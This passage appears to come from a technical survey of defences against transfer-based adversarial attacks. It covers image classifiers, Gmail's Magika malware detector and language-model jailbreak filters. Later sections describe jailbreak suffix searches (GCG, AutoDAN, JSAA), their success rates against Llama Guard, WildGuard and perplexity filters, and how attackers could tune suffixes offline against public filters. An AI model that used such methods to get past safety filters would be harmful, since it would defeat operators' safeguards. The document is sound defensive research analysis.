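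Honest users pay for this with 68 extra errors per thousand images. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Let c be the increase in errors on honest inputs, g the reduction in errors on attack inputs, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the number of times worse an attacker's success is than an ordinary mistake. The training pays if

k · q · g > (1 − q) · c

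If one input in a thousand is a Carlini-Wagner attack, k must be at least 159. That may be realistic for a filter that blocks weapons or malware, but probably not for a service that sorts holiday photos.

The training did much less against an attacker who keeps querying. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of 100 images, with 391 detections per success. On the ordinary classifier, it succeeded on 100%, with 288 detections per success. The best version of NES succeeded on only 17%, but an attacker can choose the Boundary Attack instead. The detector forces that attacker to open hundreds of accounts, while the training protects against transfer attackers, who would otherwise need only one account.

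### PubDef

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to defend against attackers who use only public models and known attack algorithms. They model this as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an algorithm, and the defender picks a classifier. The defender's score is the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images.

In a simple version, the defender trains one specialist classifier against each of four public models and chooses among the specialists at random. The attacker also chooses at random, and both use the best possible odds. The defender then averages 73.0% accuracy, because the attack often meets a specialist trained against a different public model. A single classifier trained against all four did far better, with between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy depending on which public model the attacker used. PubDef therefore trains one classifier to minimise

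L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(x′ᵢ), y)

where x′ᵢ is the image produced by the i-th combination of public model and algorithm, and πᵢ is the weight given to that combination. In practice, picking one combination at random for each training step worked about as well as anything more elaborate.

The images x′ᵢ don't depend on the classifier being trained, so the defender can build them all in advance and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

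#### Choosing the public models

Training against every public model would take a lot of computation and proved unnecessary. How the public models had been trained mattered most. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups: ordinary models, those made robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, those made robust to ℓ2 perturbations, and those made robust to natural corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-10, they trained against one model from each group. For ImageNet, they used three models because they could not find public ℓ2-robust ones.

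Leaving out one group at a time lowered accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 83.4% without the ordinary model, 80.6% without the ℓ∞ model, 60.1% without the ℓ2 model and 56.9% without the corruption-robust model. In each case the strongest attack came from the missing group. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one point.

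#### Results

The test used the 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 algorithms, and scored each classifier on whichever combination lowered its accuracy the most. The last column applies the inequality for k, assuming that one input in a thousand is an attack of the strongest kind.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strongest attack | Least k that justifies the defence |
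|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 160 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% | – |
| ImageNet | Best adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% | 480 |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 29 |

The paper also reports 62.3% for ImageNet, for a version trained with a slightly different loss. Either way, PubDef keeps nearly all of the undefended model's ordinary accuracy, which makes it far easier to justify than adversarial training.

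If PubDef still misclassifies under attack every image it gets wrong without one, the strongest attack changes the answer on about 20% of the ImageNet images that PubDef otherwise gets right ((78.6 − 63.0)/78.6), and on about 8% for CIFAR-10. Adding a perfect one-query counter to PubDef would not stop these attacks. A blind attacker, who can't tell which combination is best, should do somewhat worse.

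PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 combinations, but the others did little extra damage on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 90.3% on the combinations used in training to 88.6% on the worst of the others. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Attacking four public models at once normally helps transfer, but here it was no better than attacking the best single model.

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a few of the thousands of possible directions, so that training on a handful of perturbations covers most of the rest. Perturbations built on different ℓ∞-robust models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of their variation on three sample images. But the average similarity was 0.04 for perturbations built on ordinary models, so the explanation is incomplete.

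#### What PubDef leaves open

An attacker who obtains PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to zero. PubDef is also weak against repeated queries. The Square Attack cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8% within 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained classifier.

Adding random noise to every input, an existing defence against query-based attacks, reversed the order. With the stronger of two noise levels, PubDef scored 79.8% after 1,000 queries and the adversarially trained classifier scored 78.9%. The noise also cut PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to 88.9%, so most of the advantage of its lighter training disappears if the operator needs this much noise. In a later presentation, Sitawarin and colleagues use PubDef only against transfer attacks and leave repeated queries to stateful detection or randomness. Their published test includes the noise but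 not the stateful detector, which would not cause the same loss of accuracy.

### Attackers who train their own surrogate

PubDef assumes that the attacker trains no model. But its code is public, so an attacker with enough money and data could train a copy of PubDef and attack that.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a comparable test for speech recognition, where the attacker alters a recording so that the system transcribes it incorrectly. The defence fine-tunes a public speech model so that attacks built on the public version stop working. Against those attacks, the defended system's average word error rate was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard fine-tuning. The testers then gave the attacker the defence procedure and a surrogate trained on a large public collection of recordings. The error rates rose to 43.1% for the defended system and 45.0% for standard fine-tuning, so the defence's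 advantage shrank from 15 percentage points to about two. Also giving the attacker the target's private training data strengthened the attacks by about another 4.5 points.

Speech recognisers may differ from image classifiers in this respect, and this attacker knew the procedure exactly. But the result suggests that much of a defence's benefit can come from a mismatch between the target and the surrogates used to test it. The same doubt applies to ensemble adversarial training, which Chen and colleagues tested only with a surrogate trained in the ordinary way.

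*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tested 181 image models and nine attacks to measure what happens when only one of the surrogate and target is defended. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, attacks built on the least effective of three defended surrogates still did 4.6 percentage points more damage on average than attacks built on undefended ones. Against undefended targets, attacks built on undefended surrogates did 49.2 points more damage than those built on the best defended surrogate. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates and so understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

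These figures also show the value of keeping a defence secret. An attacker who doesn't know whether a CIFAR-10 target is defended should use an undefended surrogate unless the chance of a defence is above roughly 90%, because using a defended surrogate against an undefended target weakens the attack much more than the opposite mistake. If the operator announces the defence, the attacker will know to switch to a defended surrogate, which lowers the target's accuracy under attack by about five percentage points.

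PubDef's test partly allows for this, since half of its 24 public models were robust. The weak point is a surrogate that matches the target more closely than any of those models. Wang and colleagues found that robust components share this kind of weakness, so breaking one exposes others in its family. An operator who downloads a well-known robust component should therefore assume attackers have downloaded it too.

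### Ensembles of deliberately different models

Another approach combines several models and trains them to have different weaknesses, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. DVERGE (2020) trains each member on adversarial examples built on the other members and encourages the members to use different internal features. TRS (2021) penalises members whose gradients are large or point the same way.

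In the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, neither did well alone.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial training of one model | 85.3% | 68.8% |

To resist transfer, an ensemble's members have to differ from the attacker's surrogate, and differing from one another does not guarantee that. Suppose two members have perpendicular loss gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A surrogate with gradient (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, so one step along the surrogate's gradient raises the loss of each.

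If M models have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a single direction can have a cosine of 1/√M with every gradient. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, a cosine of 0.12 was enough to change the label, so one perturbation could in principle fool nearly 70 such models at once. Shortening the gradients helps more. If their length fell from 3 to 1, the required cosine would triple to 0.36, and one perturbation could fool only seven such models.

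Sitawarin and colleagues also built a version of TRS that penalised similarity to the public models instead of similarity among the ensemble's members. It kept 49.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, well above ordinary TRS but far below PubDef's 88.6%. They conclude that training directly on the transferred images works better than trying to control gradients.

Diversity may still help on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, TRS with adversarial training scored 39.1% under attack, compared with 32.8% for adversarial training alone and 50.8% for PubDef. However, running several models for every query takes more compute, and the ImageNet test left these ensembles out because training them would have taken too much.

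### Cleaning each image

Instead of retraining a classifier, an operator can put a separate network in front of it to remove perturbations. *MAPE* (2026) tests such a cleaner on transferred images. The attackers used two surrogates, ShuffleNet and ResNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The cleaner protected two targets that were not used in its training, VGG-19 and a vision transformer. It beat two older cleaners against all five attacks on both targets, and it rarely caused them to misclassify inputs.

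One cleaner can serve many models, which makes the approach attractive but also risky. An attacker who gets a copy of the cleaner or trains a similar one can attach it to the surrogate and build images that survive the cleaning. Wang and colleagues measured shared weaknesses in components including cleaners.

### Keeping the public copy different from the deployed one

The easiest surrogate is an exact copy of the target. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Gmail, which used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to a specialised scanner for that type. Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail had the same weights. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers made Magika misidentify its type in 90% of cases, and they got malware past the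 whole system.

One defence is designed for operators who can keep a small set of secrets about the deployed model, much as cryptography relies on secret keys. Against the defended model, even an attacker with large resources succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

The rate may exceed 20%, because no one checks whether an attachment's bytes look odd, so an attacker can change far more than 50 of them as long as the file still works. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes make evasion easier, and they present the defence as a way to make attacks take more effort. They add that publishing the model also let outsiders find the problem.

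### Altering open language models

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes fine-tuning the open models on which attackers search for jailbreak suffixes, so that the search favours certain rare tokens that usually lead to harmless replies. The search should then either get stuck or produce a suffix containing those tokens, which identify it as an attack.

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate below 0.01%, but the results give it as 0.01, which is 1%. That figure also excludes successful jailbreaks that contained the marker tokens. Including those, 124 of 1,500 attempts succeeded across three models, five attacks and 100 requests, or about 8%, compared with 53% without the defence. Of the 124, 109 contained marker tokens.

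Those numbers are for attacks on the altered models themselves. To measure transfer, Du and colleagues tested whether suffixes built on the altered models still worked on four other open models and three closed ones (Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 Mini).

| Model used to build the suffixes | Success on open models, before and after | Success on closed models, before and after | Suffixes carry the mark |
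|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0% → 14.5% | 10.3% → 10.3% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% → 8.0% | 15.0% → 10.7% | No |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.0% → 7.8% | 2.0% → 3.7% | Yes |

Transfer to closed models fell only for suffixes built on Llama-3, and those suffixes didn't carry the mark. If each closed model received 100 requests, successes fell from 45 to 32 out of 300, which could be due to chance. The rise for Qwen on open models came almost entirely from one target, where success rose from 25% to 51%.

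Even if the effect were larger, the defence would be hard to put into practice. The developer of an open model would take on the burden of protecting other companies' closed models, and attackers could keep using the unaltered versions they already have.

The method looks more useful to an operator who alters a private copy of a model. Suffixes built on an original model never succeeded on its altered version, again not counting marked jailbreaks. An attacker who knew all the marker tokens and avoided them also failed on the altered Qwen. However, this test used only 25 requests and the GCG attack, which had succeeded on 16% of them without the defence.

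Scores on general tests fell modestly, by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. Those tests don't measure false refusals, which could matter if an operator blocked every message containing a marker token. Du and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that 80% of ordinary prompts fall at or below it, which could leave up to one in five above it.

### Classifiers that read one message

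A filter can also classify each message or reply separately. If it catches a share c of the attacks that would have worked, it lowers the transfer rate from τ to τ(1 − c). Unlike a query counter, it can distinguish a harmful first message from a harmless one.

Du and colleagues compared their defence with several such filters. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Llama Guard and a similar model, WildGuard, can check either the request or the reply. The table shows the results averaged over the three unaltered models. AutoDAN generates prompts with a genetic algorithm, JSAA uses random search, and the attack in the fourth column is a variant of GCG designed to transfer well.

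| Filter | GCG | AutoDAN | GCG variant for transfer | JSAA | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% | 69% | 85% | – |
| Perplexity | 5% | 46% | 38% | 85% | 0.1 s |
| Llama Guard, request | 12% | 31% | 37% | 40% | 0.4 s |
| Llama Guard, reply | 15% | 27% | 36% | 36% | 0.4 s |
| WildGuard, request | 0% | 2% | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3 s |
| WildGuard, reply | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.2 s |

The attackers built these suffixes for the chatbots themselves, so the unfiltered rates are much higher than τ for a closed model. But the search did not use the filters, so the tests show how well a suffix gets past a filter it was not built to evade.

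The perplexity filter stopped 85% of the successful GCG attacks and none of those from AutoDAN or JSAA. Against the transfer variant, it stopped nearly all the suffixes built on Vicuna but few of those built on Qwen. An attacker can therefore easily avoid a filter for unreadable text by changing the attack or the surrogate. WildGuard did far better against every attack, probably because the harmful request remains in plain words, whatever follows it. It was slower and used about 29 gigabytes of memory.

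These rates come only from harmful requests, and a filter that refused everything would score a perfect zero. The missing quantity is φ, the share of harmless messages refused. If a share q of messages are attacks, the number of harmless messages refused for each attack blocked is

(1 − q)φ / (q · c)

If one message in a thousand is an attack and the filter catches them all, a φ of 1% means about ten false refusals for every attack stopped, and a φ of 0.1% means about one.

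Low success rates for fixed attacks are also weak evidence of how a defence will perform against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned stronger attacks against 12 recent defences for language models. According to a summary from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI-safety researchers, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

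Tuning an attack against a private filter takes repeated attempts, which a query counter can detect. If the filter is public, as Llama Guard is, the attacker can add it to the surrogate and tune the attack offline, so the finished message is again a zero-query attack. An operator can make this harder by training a private filter or modifying a public one before use.

### Remembering known attacks

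A suffix that has been caught once should be easier to catch again. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that stores the activations past messages produced inside the model, with attacks and harmless messages in separate collections. For each new message, the system finds the most similar activations in each collection, averages each group, and labels the message according to which average is closer. It uses activations from the layer where the two collections differ most.

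This defence is stateful, but it stores past attacks instead of looking for a series of similar queries from an attack in progress. Because it compares activations, it might detect the same suffix on different requests and so limit how often attackers can reuse it.

A new suffix is harder to detect. Successful suffixes tend to move the model's activation away from refusal, so the message may look more like the harmless examples than the stored attacks. To address this, Leng and colleagues add a second stage, in which one language model drafts a reply and another checks whether it was right to answer or refuse. The system then stores the result for next time. This second stage can catch an attack the first time it is submitted, but it requires extra model calls before the user gets an answer.

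The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 98%, while its introduction gives an average of 85% over five open models and six attacks. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so neither figure determines φ. If the error rate were the same for attacks and harmless messages, and one message in a thousand were an attack, 98% accuracy would mean about 20 false refusals for each attack blocked, and 85% would mean about 176.
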